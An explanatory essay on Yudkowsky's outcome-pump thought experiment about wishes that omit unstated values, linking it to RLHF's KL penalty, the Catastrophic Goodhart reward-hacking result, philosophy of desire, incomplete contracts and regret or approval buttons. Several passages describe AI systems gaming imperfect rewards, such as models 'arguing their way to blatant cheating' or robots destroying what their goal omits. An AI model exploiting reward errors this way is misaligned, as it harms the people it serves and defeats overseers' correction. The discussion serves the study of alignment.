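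### The same rule in language models

Developers of language models use a similar formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they start with a base model that has learned to predict text, train a reward model to score its answers as people would, and then adjust the language model to score highly. They usually also penalise it for moving away from the base model, measuring the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $P$ and a base distribution $Q$, this is $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as $P$ puts more probability on outcomes that are rare under $Q$.

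If $U(x)$ is the reward for answer $x$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, training aims for the highest average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Where a best solution exists, it is

$$P(x)\;\propto\;Q(x)\,e^{U(x)/\beta}$$

which is again a base probability times a weight. The son's steep setting is a case of it. A weight that grows tenfold every 10 metres is the same as $e^{U/\beta}$ with distance as the reward and $\beta$ at about 4.3. Raise $\beta$ above about 6.5 and the rescue becomes more likely than the explosion. The important difference is that the pump's weights stop at 1, whereas $e^{U/\beta}$ has no ceiling unless the reward does.

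Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how a penalty that relies on base rates can fail. Kwa had previously cited the pump's base rates in its defense. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error, and ask how often the error is extreme. Larger errors become rarer exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

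With heavy tails, the penalty can be almost useless. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$. Shifting just enough probability to give errors above a million a chance of one in 10,000 raises the average reward by at least about 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.003. If the chance of an error larger than $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same shift would produce a divergence of about 100. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, such policies may be no more useful than the base model.

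They also analysed a setting almost identical to the son's threshold wish, in which one picks at random from the outcomes that score above $t$. If the errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising $t$ eventually brings no benefit, because the outcomes that pass have huge errors and only average true value. If the errors instead have very light tails and the true value has no upper limit, raising $t$ makes the true value grow without limit. Independence is an optimistic assumption for the burning building, because the blast that throws the mother so far also kills her, leaving her worse off than if her son had done nothing.

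They tested two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice, partly by scoring tens of thousands of sequences of text. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.026 in reward, at a large KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible sequences, so it can't rule out others with even higher rewards. But other researchers had already found that training too hard against small reward models makes answers worse, which light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't explain. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent of the true value. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback succeeds.

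Developers have also changed how they apply the penalty. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, OpenAI's 2019 training code adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, whereas the current open-source package open-instruct uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05. A target limits how far the model moves, but with a fixed $\beta$ a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for moving further. Neither method helps much with heavy-tailed errors, because in that case the model hardly has to move.

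*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong post from May 2025, examines how much any of this matters, using the exploding building as its main example. It starts from the premise that such failures were very common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but fairly uncommon in language models. It reviews training methods from 1983 to 2024 and finds that they increasingly limit how much a model's behaviour can change in one step. The post argues that a model which has learned to take grandma out through the front door will generally not blow up the house, even for a high expected reward, unless similar strategies have worked for it before.

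Later research gives this some support. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples and found that, for similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's existing abilities. They attribute this to a bias towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model. The model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly reinforces things it already did fairly often. When many solutions succeed equally well, the situation resembles the 20-metre threshold, because the base distribution determines which of them is chosen. But the researchers measured forgotten skills, so their results don't show that the nearest solution is also harmless.

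A penalty that measures each update only from the previous one also won't stop small changes from adding up. If each of 20 successive updates doubles the odds of some behaviour, its odds rise about a millionfold. The May 2025 post acknowledges that we want to limit changes to *outcomes*, and that limiting changes to a model's *actions* doesn't quite do that. A sceptical reply suggests that the KL penalty keeps a model from producing gibberish but does little to restrain its long-term plans, since a model can still argue its way to blatant cheating in well-written paragraphs. A plan to blow up the building might likewise consist entirely of ordinary English sentences.

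## What are the unstated constraints, and how many are there?

The son's wish left out most of what he cared about, whatever distribution the pump samples from. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky lists more than a dozen omissions, many of them as unanswered questions. The omissions fall into four kinds.

| Kind of constraint | Yudkowsky's cases | What he decides |
|---|---|---|
| The result for the mother | Alive, unburned, untraumatised, still in touch with her son and friends | Ranks them, from safe and well down to roasted alive |
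| The means | An explosion, crumbling walls, a purple monster, waiting until the fire is out | Objects to all of them, but prefers the monster to the fire |
| Costs to others | The family dog, a stranger, one or two murderers, every copy and memory of a Bach fugue | Accepts the dog's death, rejects swapping a stranger's life for hers, leaves the rest open |
| What counts as her | A body without a head, a head without a body, a frozen head | Leaves them all open |

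Most of the limits on means are really conditions on the result. The son forbids the explosion because he foresees that it would kill his mother, and the monster is a poor rescuer because it would terrify her. The means seem to matter in themselves in only one case. Yudkowsky asks whether it makes a difference if the murderer dies trying to save her "from the goodness of his heart". The murderer dies and the mother lives either way, so anyone who answers yes cares about how the outcome came about. A wish that describes only the outcome can't express that preference.

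Very few of these constraints are prohibitions. For example, being swallowed by a wormhole and left on a desert island is worse for the mother than going home but better than dying. The closest to an absolute rule is that the son wouldn't trade another human life for hers, but Yudkowsky immediately asks whether he would trade a murderer's life, and then two murderers' lives. He also asks whether it would matter if she had a terminal illness and would die in eighteen months anyway.

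The pump can handle both prohibitions, which have a reset probability of 1, and trade-offs, which have a reset probability between 0 and 1. But confusing them is dangerous. Suppose that in the most likely rescue, the dog runs to alert a fireman and is then hit by a car. If the son forbids all harm to the dog, he rules out that future, and his mother may burn.

Trade-offs also take more information to describe than prohibitions. Suppose the son cares about ten yes-or-no features of the outcome. If each one adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others, ten numbers describe his preferences. If the importance of each depends on all the rest, he may need a separate number for every combination, or 1,024 in total. With twenty features, he may need over a million. Real preferences presumably fall between these extremes, but the features in Yudkowsky's cases do interact. Burns matter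 only if the mother survives, and a terminal illness changes how much the son would give up to save her.

The list is missing attitudes to risk, which the son also needs. Blumberg (2021), in *Wishing, Decision Theory, and Two-Dimensional Content*, uses the example of Sue, who can insure a million-dollar house for $100 against a one-in-1,000 chance that it burns down. She will almost certainly waste the money, but her expected loss without insurance is $1,000, so she wants to buy it. If she forgets to ask her broker, she wishes she had. On this account, wishes depend on how likely and how bad the outcomes are. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay hoped he would use the pump if he had no other way to get his mother out. He wrote that the result might be worse than letting her burn, but there would at least be a chance of a good result. The wish also leaves out how large a chance he would need.

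### Why people leave them out

Yudkowsky argues that people never consider plans they would find abhorrent. His evidence is that biologists, including Wynne-Edwards, Allee and Brereton, failed to foresee cannibalism. They were making a prediction rather than a wish, so they had no reason to leave anything out for brevity. A wisher with the same blind spot can't remove it just by speaking more carefully.

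That doesn't explain why people leave out conditions they could easily name. The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account in lectures in 1967. He held that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, which includes giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) quotes the linguist Jerrold Katz, who asked readers to imagine how long utterances would be if speakers had to spell everything out. Instead of "Thank God, he's gone", a speaker would have to identify the man who had just asked the stupid question about the mental and the physical, and say that he had left the room.

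Saying too much can even mislead. If the son begged a passer-by to get his mother out alive, and without blowing up the building, the passer-by might reasonably ask whether there was a bomb. *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh, 2023) quotes the philosopher Kent Bach's complaint that explicitness often "guards against something that does not need to be guarded against". Bach makes an exception for drawing up contracts and programming computers. Both exceptions apply here, because the Open-Source Wish Project drafts contracts and the son's future function is a small computer program.

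Yudkowsky tells the son that he failed to ask for what he really wanted. On Grice's account, that is true of the request he entered into the pump, but the one he shouted would have been adequate if someone had been there to hear it, because a cooperative listener would have inferred the constraints he left unstated.

### Saying what you want without saying all of it

Philosophers of desire have argued about a similar gap. Delia Graff Fara (2012), in *Specifying Desires*, considers Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. This report of her desire is true but leaves out part of its content, because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal, and a poisoned minnow wouldn't satisfy her.

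Fara's point supports Yudkowsky's main observation but corrects how he puts it. Yudkowsky treats the son's wish for distance as different from what the son wanted, but the son did also want his mother out of the building. That description was just less specific than his actual desire. His mistake was to give the pump an even less specific description, her distance from the building, as though it were complete.

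Some philosophers dispute the intuition about the minnow, so Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue from behaviour instead. Millie is eating a biscuit and wants some milk, but the only milk in the fridge is spoiled. People are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. If any milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk. She isn't, so her desire must be for something more specific.

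One could reply that Millie does have some inclination to drink the spoiled milk, but her wish not to be sick overrides it, just as Portia wants a Porsche but doesn't buy one because it would ruin her. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer that Portia still finds the car alluring, whereas the spoiled milk has nothing that Millie likes about milk. They also offer a case with no competing desire. Trina wants a tree planted by tonight to hide her neighbour's full-size plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*, and she believes only bonsais are available. She wouldn't mind having a bonsai, but she makes no effort to get one.

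Yudkowsky's examples include both kinds of case. If the mother ends up dead on the lawn, the son gets nothing he hoped for, as with the spoiled milk. A rescue that kills the dog is more like the Porsche, since he gets what he wanted but regrets losing the dog. Anyone who understood the wish would know that it includes her survival, while the dog's life is a separate value that one particular rescue happens to threaten. Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can predict which values a wish will involve is therefore much more convincing for things like the dog than for her survival.

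Philosophers disagree about whether satisfying a desire takes more than making its stated content true. Farokhi Kakesh discusses Jamie, who wants a Persian rug for his living room and receives one made to hang on the wall. The philosopher David Braun holds that this satisfies Jamie's desire for a Persian rug, although Jamie himself is unsatisfied. Farokhi Kakesh disagrees and attributes the puzzle to two readings of what Jamie said. The pump's owner can ignore this dispute, because both sides accept that the gift isn't what Jamie was after, and a pump would need the missing condition wherever it belongs.

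### Conditions that cancel a wish

A person may want an ice cream later if she still feels like one. If she doesn't, going without it hardly thwarts her. The 2008 blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* discusses "Desires", an article by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley that builds a general theory on such cases. They argue that every desire has an object and a condition, and that when the condition fails, the desire is cancelled, like a bet that is called off.

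McDaniel and Bradley applied this even to an ordinary desire for Bob to be happy, which they took to be conditional on his happiness not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. The post's author objected that in that case he would still want Bob to be happy, but would want even more to avoid a billion deaths, and would be sorry about Bob. Bradley agreed in the comments that "the outweighing story seems better there". This further supports treating most unstated constraints as trade-offs.

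The author also warned against finding conditional desires everywhere. Someone who wants tea if there is sugar probably just wants tea and sugar, since a lack of sugar would disappoint him. By the same test, the son wants his mother out and alive. If he entered her survival as a cancelling condition instead, the pump would accept any future in which she died. If she had the invented 5% chance of rescue and otherwise died in the fire, both futures would have a weight of 1, so her chance of rescue would stay at 5%. A comment under the post suggests that a person with a conditional desire may also prefer having it satisfied to having it cancelled. The son would need to enter that preference too.

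The wish itself can also disappear. *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw, 2019) separates desires that end in the normal way, as hunger does when someone eats, from those that end some other way, such as when someone takes a desire-erasing pill. Shaw cites Wittgenstein's joke that, on Bertrand Russell's theory of desire, if a punch in the stomach took away his appetite for an apple, then the punch was what he originally wanted. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking the pump for one's own future satisfaction, and admitted that the pump might rewire the owner's brain to hate his mother (though he thought a proper rescue far more likely). So the son also wants to go on caring about her, and no description of where she is or how she feels would include that.

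### What a request takes for granted

In *Literal meaning*, first published in 1978, John Searle (2012) argued that even the literal meaning of a sentence generally applies only against a set of background assumptions. Recanati quotes two of his later examples. Someone who orders a steak with fried potatoes assumes that it won't be encased in concrete or stuffed into his pockets. Someone told to cut the grass hasn't obeyed if he stabs the lawn with a knife, nor has someone told to cut a cake if he runs a lawnmower over it. Searle thought that the word "cut" isn't ambiguous and that we understand these orders because we know how people cut grass and how they cut cakes.

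Recanati makes three points about these assumptions. They have no definite number. They affect what counts as obeying, so if people regularly sliced grass into strips to sell to customers who wanted a lawn in a hurry, the knife might be the right tool. Nobody can write them all into the sentence, because the added words need background assumptions of their own. *A contextualist challenge* quotes Searle's statement that the assumptions "are not all and could not all be realized" in a sentence's structure. On Grice's account, a speaker could usually spell out what he had left unsaid, but Searle's argument implies that he could never spell out all of it.

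This is good support for Yudkowsky's view that better wording can't make a wish safe. It also shows that some unstated constraints concern words and customs and have little to do with values. For example, the clause about crumbling walls in Yudkowsky's parody wish is needed only because of what "outside" means. If the son could give the pump his ranking of outcomes directly, he wouldn't need the word, and the constraint would disappear.

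### Counting constraints and counting bits

Yudkowsky writes of "the seemingly unlimited number of required patches", and Searle's assumptions are just as hard to count, but a short rule can imply an endless list. Encasing a steak in concrete, in glass and in tar are three different mistakes, and anyone could invent more. The rule "He has to be able to eat it" excludes them all. Similarly, a chess program of modest size gives a move for more positions than anyone could write down.

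This is why Yudkowsky measures the Kolmogorov complexity of the son's values, the length of the shortest program for them, instead of counting constraints. He argues that it must be finite because a brain is not infinitely complicated. In a 2024 comment, he suggested that it might be a few tens of thousands of bits. He was confident only that it was more than a hundred and less than a billion, and he thought any figure in that range would present roughly the same problem. For convenience he wrote of "13,333 bits or whatever", a placeholder that he didn't derive from anything.

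A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities. Ten such answers pick out one possibility from 1,024, and $n$ answers pick out one from $2^n$. Stored as plain text at eight bits a character, 100 bits is about a dozen characters, 13,333 bits is about 280 words (which a person could type in a few minutes), and a billion bits is 125 megabytes. Yudkowsky called these approximately the same problem, despite the difference in size, because his comment was about what kind of information has to get into the function that steers the machine, as opposed to the machine's knowledge. He allowed that supplying this information might be as easy as having people enter 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

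They would have to choose the questions well. If a device already assigns 99% probability to a particular answer, hearing the answer supplies only about 0.08 bits on average, so supplying 13,333 bits would take at least 165,000 such answers. Asking the son "Do you mind if your mother explodes?" is useless if the device already has an accurate model of people, but his answer could supply a whole bit if it has none.

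The total therefore depends on what is already in the device. Formally, Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a programming language. If $K_U(x)$ and $K_V(x)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs for $x$ in languages $U$ and $V$, then

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c_{UV}$$

where $c_{UV}$ depends on the two languages and not on $x$. The reason is that a program in one language can be run in the other by adding a translator, whose length is fixed. For a very large object, the translator hardly matters. For an object of 13,333 bits, the translator could easily be longer than the program. One could even design a language with a single-symbol instruction meaning "judge this as the son would". His values would then be very cheap to state, because all the complexity would be in the language.

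Probabilities give the same result. In an ideal code, an object with prior probability $P(x)$ takes $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, so one with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten. The son's values are astronomically improbable, and so take many bits to state, under a prior that treats every possible arrangement of preferences alike, but they take far fewer under a prior based on how people behave. A passer-by already has nearly all of this information, so he needs only a few words from the son. The language or the prior is what Searle called the background, and the son's future function is short because he writes it as if the pump shared his background.

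We can't prove by calculation that the true figure is large, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general, and failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists. Yudkowsky thinks it is large because people value many things, which don't reduce to happiness or reproductive fitness. That is some evidence, but a short program can produce varied judgements, as the chess example shows. The complexity of the brain isn't a good estimate either, since plenty of what is in a brain, such as a nervous tic, has nothing to do with its owner's values. But moral philosophers have been proposing short formulas for centuries, and people keep finding consequences of them that they can't accept, which suggests that the figure is large.

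### Do the answers exist before anyone asks?

Several early commenters on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that there was anything definite to measure. One argued that much of a person's interpretation of a wish may not exist until somebody asks about a particular case. Another said the answers may depend on the order of the questions or on what the person has studied, so even a very powerful genie would find nothing real corresponding to "how I interpret the wish". Others mentioned hormones, what the wisher had for lunch, and conflicting impulses.

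This is consistent with the claim that the complexity is finite. A program of finite length could take the order of the questions and what the son ate for lunch as inputs, and return whatever he would say in those circumstances. But it would give different answers to the same question depending on those inputs, and somebody would still have to choose which answer counts as what he wants.

A later commenter replied that such cases don't matter much. Suppose a genie must choose between a 200-year life with a 20% chance of a painful death and a 201-year life with a 21% chance. The wisher may have no settled preference, but for that reason he won't much mind which he gets. He would clearly and strongly object if the genie prolonged his life by turning him into a fungal colony, even if he had never thought about that possibility.

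The reply works for near-ties, but some questions are hard to settle and still matter greatly to the people who face them. Yudkowsky asks whether Terri Schiavo is a person. She was an American woman in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. A son deciding whether a frozen head is still his mother might be no more certain than her family was, and he would care just as much as they did.

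A more practical way to shorten the list is to include only values that outrank the wish. The son can safely omit anything he would accept losing to save his mother. Under Yudkowsky's own rankings, the son can leave out the dog and the purple monster, since he would prefer either rescue to leaving her in the fire. He might get a worse rescue than he could have had, but he would still be glad he used the pump. For a single rescue, the remaining list might be quite short.

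To use this test, though, he has to consider the largest loss a future could involve, not just the usual one. He can leave out one dog, but perhaps not every dog in the country. Other people's lives clearly have to be included, wherever they are. One commenter imagined the pump bursting a dam a few hundred metres upriver. The water might put out the fire and carry the mother clear of the building, possibly alive, and then destroy a town ten miles downstream. The son would never accept that outcome, but the pump's scanners cover only the area nearby, so he couldn't have included the town even if he had thought of it.

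## Can the wish be repaired with more clauses or a cancel button?

The son's most obvious remedy is to add clauses to the wish. Yudkowsky thinks this can't work, because each clause records the son's judgment of only one way the rescue might go. The rule against explosions doesn't include the reasons behind it, so it doesn't stop the mother from falling out of a window. A wish that covered every path would be the giant lookup table that Yudkowsky warns about.

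In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky compares the patches to entries in an imaginary calculator he had described four days earlier in *Artificial Addition* (2007). The people in that parable can add but don't know how they do it, so their experts type sums into calculators one at a time. Covering every pair of whole numbers from zero to 100 takes 10,201 entries, and anyone who asks for 200 plus 200 gets an error message. Covering every pair of 32-bit numbers would take about 18 billion billion. A real processor needs only a rule for adding a single column, which it applies 32 times. The rule has eight cases because each column combines two binary digits and a carry.

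Yudkowsky also mocked the experts' plans for working around their ignorance. One wants a machine that learns sums by observing apples, another wants it to read the Web, and a third wants to train neural networks without understanding how they add. He commented that "somehow the clever ideas never work." Some have since worked very well. Neural networks trained largely on web text now do arithmetic, translate and write software, using rules that nobody programmed.

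One later reader of the wishes essay pointed this out and suspected that the same mistake affects its argument about wishes. The mistake does affect part of that argument. Learned systems succeeded where longer lists of hand-written rules had failed, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's complaint about tables. But people built those systems without first understanding the skills involved, so the son's inability to write down his values doesn't prove that no machine could acquire them. His pump can't learn, though, so he can only add clauses to his wish.

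### When another clause helps

Another reader objected that patching does make progress. The pump favours likely events, so if the son keeps adding conditions (his mother must be whole, uninjured, of sound mind and moving slowly), ordinary rescues should eventually become more likely than freak ones.

The pump's arithmetic shows when this is right. Let $G$ be the total of base probability times weight over the futures the son would be glad of, and $B$ the same total over the bad futures his wish still allows. His chance of a good result is

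$$\frac{G}{G+B}$$

A clause that forbids only bad futures makes $B$ smaller and leaves $G$ alone, so it always improves his chance.

This example uses the wish that accepts any distance over 20 metres. It keeps the earlier invented figures, which gave the mother a 0.05 chance of rescue and a 0.9 chance of dying inside and being carried out the next day, and adds a 0.01 chance that she falls to her death just past the 20-metre line.

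| The wish | Main bad futures it still allows | Chance of a good rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20 m away | Her body leaves the next day; fatal fall | 5% |
| Over 20 m away within 20 minutes | Fatal fall | 83% |
| The same, and never moving faster than a fireman could carry her | None of those listed | Nearly 100% |

Two clauses are enough here, and neither mentions explosions or windows. They work because an ordinary rescue was already fairly likely and the main ways to fail were easy to foresee.

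Each added clause also makes the remaining futures more likely, including disasters the son hasn't thought of. When he forbids a future, the pump spreads its probability over the others in proportion. Suppose there is a one-in-100-million chance that a dam bursts and the flood carries his mother gently past the line but destroys a town downstream. The first wish hardly changes that chance. Adding both clauses raises it to one in five million, 20 times what it would be without the pump. The son would probably accept that risk, but the people in the town might not.

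Extra clauses help much less with the open-ended score, whose weight grows tenfold with every 10 metres. Under that score, the explosion was 200 times as likely as the rescue. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-trillion chance that a freak whirlwind lifts the mother out of a window and drops her 150 metres away. While explosions are allowed, the whirlwind is a tenth as likely as the explosion. Once the son forbids explosions, it is 20 times as likely as the rescue. If he forbids whirlwinds too, the next candidate can be ten times less likely for each extra 10 metres it moves her and still match the whirlwind's score, so he would do better to stop rewarding distance.

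Adding clauses also fails when a good rescue is nearly impossible. If nobody has called the fire brigade and the chance of rescue is one in a trillion, the son has to forbid every accident more likely than that, and he has never heard of most of them.

A manufacturer could add clauses in advance. One reader expected real pumps to have built-in rules against moving living things at high speed, dropping them from a height or exposing them to dangerous heat, and to reject any wish that would break those rules. Most wishes would fail, and some people would die when a less restricted pump might have saved them, but the same rules would work for every customer.

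An early commenter named Eric argued that no real technology reaches its users without being refined for use at every stage, and asked who would pay for further research into a device that might kill its customers' families. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough pump could bring a more powerful one into existence. Rules that seemed to work on a device weaker than its owner would then fail on a stronger one. The breakdown limit gives one reason to believe him. A pump that breaks less often can reach less likely futures, which nobody would have seen while testing the older model.

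### What happens to whatever the wish omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about incomplete goals. In its model, $L$ attributes describe the state of the world $s$, and a person wants more of each one. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits which combinations are possible. $C$ rises with every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute $k$ also has a minimum value $b_k$. The person gives a robot a goal that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world until the goal's score is as high as possible.

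Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees to raise an attribute that does count. That would increase its score, so the state wouldn't be final.

An invented example with two attributes shows how this works. Let $d$ be the mother's distance from the fire and $h$ her condition, with $d+h\le 10$, so beyond a certain point, moving her farther away worsens her condition. Let the son's utility be $-(2^{-d}+2^{-h})$, so the harm from a shortage of either attribute doubles with each point lost. She starts in good condition but too close to the fire, and the robot's goal includes only distance.

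| State | Distance | Condition | Son's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 9 | −0.50 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| Final state, if the floor for condition is 0 | 10 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Final state, if the floor is −10 | 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

The robot helps at first, so if the son checked on it early, he would think his wish was working well. Past the halfway point, each step does more harm than good, and the final state is worse than the fire he started with.

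The last row illustrates the second theorem, which assumes that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the world either impossible or unacceptable, wherever the person draws the line. (Formally, the set of states that are possible and have utility of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$.) Then for any level of utility, however low, the robot will end up below that level if the floor under one omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, so the guarantee holds only under this assumption.

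They illustrate the theorem with a content recommendation website that has four goals: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of its community. Its designers can score only two of the four. Whichever two they choose, total utility eventually falls below where it began. The theorem also applies to longer lists, even if the goal omits only one attribute out of a thousand.

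This is close to Yudkowsky's claim about wishes, but it rests on two assumptions that a wish need not meet. First, the robot never stops improving its score, whereas a pump with a 20-metre threshold gains nothing from the 21st metre. Second, every omitted attribute competes with the ones in the goal. The mother's safety plausibly does compete with moving her very far very fast, but a wish for distance has no tendency to destroy copies of Bach's fugue. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the son must list everything he values, only the things that compete with distance, and he may not know which those are.

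Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined what happens if the person can revise the goal as the robot works. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a great deal of something omitted for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe move is to switch it off at once. The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as needed to raise the others. The person can then ask for whatever is worth most at the moment, relative to the room it takes up, let the robot work briefly, and ask again. In the example, distance is worth 256 times as much as condition at the start, so the son asks for distance. He stops when the two become equally valuable, and his mother is then in the best possible state.

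The pump's owner can't supervise a wish this way, because he experiences only a future that the pump has already accepted. He could try a series of small wishes, each for his mother to get a metre nearer the door, and check on her between them. This would work only if he could see her and none of the steps killed her.

### How contracts survive their gaps

People often give one another incomplete instructions, and the results are rarely fatal. James Miller, another early commenter on the wishes essay, noted that first-year law students learn that every clear rule gives a bad outcome in some cases, which is why judges need some discretion.

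*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) develops this comparison. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party receives for every action in every state of the world. Such contracts are almost never possible, because the parties can't imagine every state, drafting costs money, and some things that matter can't be proved in court. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The son has all of these problems more severely, because he is drafting in a hurry beside a fire.

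The difference lies in the law and custom surrounding the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier safety research, in which a robot earns its reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learned its route when the room was empty, and now it knocks over a vase standing in the way because doing so doesn't affect its reward. A human mover on the same terms, paid by the box and told nothing about vases, would walk round it. She knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, that other people would think badly of her, and that she would feel guilty. Courts and custom in effect add a clause about vases to her contract, and both sides knew this when they agreed to it.

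The clause missing from the robot's instructions would need exceptions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and there isn't time to go round, the mover should break the vase. But perhaps she shouldn't if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider giving a machine a fixed set of norms as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that a robust solution would need a machine that can consult the norms around it, as the mover does.

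The pump can't consult anything, and the threat of a lawsuit would not alter its reset probabilities. Courts also fill many gaps after the damage by making someone pay for it, which is reasonable when the damage is rotten peas.

The son can take one practical lesson from the economics. When an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who argued that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, since teachers paid by scores would neglect everything the tests miss. The 20-metre threshold resembles the fixed salary because it rewards the measurable part of the rescue only up to a point, which leaves less reason to sacrifice the rest.

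### The Regret Button

A cancel button seems to remove the need for more clauses, because the son can apply his whole judgement to what actually happens, even an explosion he didn't foresee. But the pump detects only the button press, not his regret. There may be no press because he is content, or because he is unconscious or dead, the button is broken, or he hasn't found out what went wrong.

With the button included, the pump's formula multiplies each outcome's base probability by its weight and by the chance that the button stays unpressed if that outcome happens. (This treats a press as certain to cause a reset, while Yudkowsky treats it as nearly certain.) Suppose the son never presses the button after a rescue, and something stops him from pressing it after one explosion in 1,000.

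| How the weight grows | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 10 m | Explosion, 200 to 1 | Rescue, 5 to 1 |
| Tenfold every 5 m | Explosion, 2 billion to 1 | Explosion, 2 million to 1 |

The button divides the odds of an explosion by 1,000 in both rows. This makes rescue more likely than an explosion in the first row but makes no practical difference in the second. If the button failed only once in a million explosions, the odds would favor rescue by 5,000 to 1 in the first row but would still favor an explosion by 2,000 to 1 in the second.

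So the button does make the mother safer when the score is mild, but it puts the son in far more danger if only his own death ever stops him from pressing it. Without the button, the first row gives an explosion about 99.5% of the time, and he survives nearly all of them, so his own risk is about one in 1,000. With the button, an explosion happens about one time in six, and he dies in every one, because the pump has discarded all the explosions he survived. The beam that kills him in the story is therefore less of a coincidence than it looks, since an explosion is only kept if something stops him from reaching the button.

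He couldn't have foreseen this from his past use of the pump. He remembers never pressing the button, but he would remember that whether the pump had always pleased him or had sometimes prevented him from pressing it. The button also doesn't protect against harm he doesn't hear about while he has the pump. If the dam bursts and he learns about the town only after throwing the pump away, the flood counts as a success.

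### Asking for approval instead

With the Regret Button, the pump treats silence as consent. Several readers proposed instead that time reset unless the user approves. A dead user can't approve, so killing him would no longer prevent a reset.

The earliest version, in the comments on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, uses no scanners or distances. The pump resets unless the son enters a long password, which he does when he is satisfied. quinesie, a newcomer to LessWrong, later suggested an "Accept Outcome" button with a time limit. quinesie argued that the equivalent AI would fail by making useless proposals until someone gave it better instructions or turned it off, which is far better than throwing someone's mother out of a building.

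Others replied that this produces a universe in which the button goes down, but not necessarily one that anybody likes. The building might collapse on the son, and a brick might land on the button. If the button is a state in a computer, a cosmic ray might flip the bit. These objections have the same form as the pump's breakdown limit. The son gets what he wants only if genuine approval is more likely than false approval.

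A falling brick won't enter the right password, because there are about five billion billion possible strings of 12 letters and digits. But a longer password doesn't protect against causes that act through the son himself. The commenter who suggested a keypad for a PIN mentioned two of these: a very odd stroke that makes him enter the code while his mother is still inside, and an opponent of outcome pumps who holds a gun to his head. Suppose these have a combined chance of one in a million. If the chance of a good rescue is 0.05, genuine approval is 50,000 times as likely as false approval. If it is one in a trillion, false approval is a million times as likely as genuine approval, and would probably come from the gunman's threat.

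The same commenter proposed a "failsafe random source" to limit how improbable an event the device can cause. One way to build it is to have the pump accept a run at random, say one time in 1,000, whatever happens in it. The acceptance rate then can't fall below one in 1,000, so no outcome can become more than 1,000 times as likely as it was. When the chance of rescue is 0.05, the son's mother is still rescued about 98% of the time. When it is one in a trillion, the pump almost always ends up accepting a run at random, and the son loses his mother as he would have without the pump. The chance of a stroke or a gunman rises to about one in 1,000 at most.

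This seems to be the best repair any reader found, and it is a serious counterexample to the claim that no wish is safe with the pump. It depends on nobody improving the machine, however. Another reader suggested running pumps in groups of three, with each pump resetting time if another failed. If each breaks once in a billion uses, and they break independently, all three fail together once in a billion billion billion. The owner could then wish for much less likely things, but much less likely accidents could also satisfy the wish. The reader wondered whether ten pumps spread around the world would cause an asteroid strike.

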